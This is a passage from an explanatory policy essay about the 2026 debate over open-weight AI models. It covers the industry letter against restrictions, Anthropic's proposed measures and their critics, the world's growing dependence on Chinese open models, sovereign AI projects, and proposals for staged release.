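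The letter asks the government to help start-ups and researchers pay for computing and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. It proposes narrow legal measures against unlawful copying of closed models. Its signatories have commercial reasons to support it. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs a model, so it gains if thousands of companies run their own. A cloud company can rent out servers for a model it did not have to pay to train. The signatories would therefore probably have signed whatever the risk of misuse, though that doesn't make their arguments wrong.

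The coalition resembles the alliance of software companies and campaigners that fought the encryption controls, but it formed in eight days rather than years, and before the government had published any rule. Officials who propose a rule now will face organised opposition from the start, which they would not have faced in 2023.

### Anthropic's answer and its critics

Some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban on open weights to protect its business. In a denial that Anthropic published in late July, Dario Amodei called open models without dangerous abilities a public good. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States and use it for conquest or repression. Whether the model is open hardly matters to that threat, and the most dangerous model might be a secret one that only an army can use. Amodei's second fear is misuse by criminals and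 terrorists, which open weights may make worse. But forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not prevent that misuse, because the ban would rarely apply to the people responsible.

Amodei supports three other measures: keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, stopping large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Amodei agrees with much of the industry letter, including its claim that open weights give customers more control, but rejects its assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers.

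Critics can fairly point out that all three measures would also help Anthropic. The first two would slow its Chinese competitors, and the third, testing, would be harder for open models to pass, because a company that hosts a risky model can add filters and monitor users. Brookings warns that American rules penalising open weights would favour closed companies at home and leave other countries to lead in open models. The investor Bill Gurley argued in the Washington Post that licensing open models as a danger went against the free-market principles behind American innovation. Kapoor and Narayanan worry about escalation, and ask anyone who wants restrictions to say in advance where they would stop.

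The tests could be a good idea even if their supporters are self-interested. If open models are harder to make safe, more of them will fail a fair test, which is a drawback of the test but not evidence of bad faith. A more serious weakness, which Amodei acknowledges, is that testing would have to be worldwide to be effective. Amodei thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons, since an epidemic would threaten it too. Until it does, Chinese companies can publish models that American testers have never approved.

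### Dependence on open models

Use of open-weight models has grown quickly. Chinese open models rose from 1.2 per cent of use in OpenRouter's figures in late 2024 to nearly 30 per cent a year later, according to Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026). Fedasiuk says they handled most of the world's AI workloads by August 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the enormous use of ChatGPT and other closed services, unless it covers only some kinds of traffic, but use of Chinese open models has clearly grown.

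Governments depend on open weights too. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 government-backed projects in 67 countries that aim for greater self-reliance in AI. Among the projects that build a model and whose base model is disclosed, most have fine-tuned a foreign open-weight model. Three-fifths of these foreign models are American, with Meta's Llama the most common. Chinese models were almost absent before 2025 but now appear in the projects of six countries, including Egypt, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

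*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares China's free models to Huawei's telecom equipment. In this comparison, a developer gives away the weights, sells the products around them and profits as customers come to depend on it. Customers are less dependent than they were with telecom equipment, because they can run the weights without the developer. The dependence is stronger for chips, cloud services and future versions.

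Government action can itself speed up the move to open weights. When the Commerce Department's order shut down Anthropic's two models in June, customers abroad saw that the US government could cut them off without notice. This gave some of those affected a reason to choose models that no host can switch off. Lawfare reports that Sakana, a Japanese developer, then advertised a model free of "the risk of export controls", and that Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged customers to use open-weight models to "control their fate".

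How much disruption late regulation causes depends on the rule. A ban on using existing models would disrupt every business and ministry that had built on one, and the disruption would grow with each new user. A licence for future releases would leave those systems running. It would affect people who had counted on free updates, though an old model would keep working for most of them while they waited. Opposition to the two rules may differ less than their effects do, because companies that fear the ban have an interest in resisting the licence as a first step towards it.

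Users also face the opposite risk, that the supply of free models will stop. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, which Vivek Chilukuri wrote in October, describes Beijing's draft export controls as a potential shift in its long support for open-weight models, and considers what they would mean for countries that want AI under their own control. About 40 per cent of the national model projects that CNAS tracks now train a model from scratch, partly for fear that foreign suppliers will cut them off. These models are far behind the leading ones, but can be good enough for a particular job. The Swiss canton of Ticino uses a version of Apertus, a model trained in Switzerland, to translate confidential documents, which it does better than one of Meta's Llama models.

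### Openness as a source of options

Supporters of open release also value keeping options open, but they mean the user's options. A company that has downloaded a model can change hosts, adapt the model or keep using it after the developer stops supporting it. AISI lists this stability among the benefits of open weights, which some of its own safety research requires. The industry letter adds that a few closed models would be single points of failure, since one breach or fault could affect everyone who relied on them.

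Restriction may also have effects that a later government can't reverse. The OECD notes that a policy's costs, like the damage it prevents, can be irreversible, for example when a business has bought equipment that has only one use. If a licensing requirement drove open-weight developers out of business and their researchers abroad, abolishing it would not bring them back. If two or three companies became indispensable to banks, schools and ministries in the meantime, ending that dependence could be too expensive for any government to attempt, which would also be a form of foreclosure.

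This argument is strong against a long, general ban but weaker against a delay of some months for a few of the most capable models, because less capable models would stay available and competitors could keep building with them. There is little evidence that a lead of that length lets a company entrench itself. Leading closed models have had roughly that lead for the past two years, while open-weight models have gained users rapidly.

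The claims about research and defence also depend on timing. Much research on how models work can use year-old weights, and a developer can let selected outsiders study newer ones on its own machines, though only on the developer's terms. Defenders have a stronger case for needing recent models, as Hugging Face found after its break-in. Tse and colleagues expect open weights to help defenders respond faster and rely less on central services, but only if these defences spread faster than open models improve and reach attackers.

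Their framework for open-weight developers makes the acceptable level of risk depend on how well prepared society is at release. A model that can break into most hospital networks might be too dangerous to publish one year and acceptable the next, once hospitals have fixed the flaws it exploits. Özcan and colleagues propose a similar scheme with several degrees of openness, in which a developer moves to the next degree only after showing that it is safe. Both schemes keep the eventual benefits of open weights, but they work only if somebody can make a developer wait, and as of December 2026 no law in the United States does.
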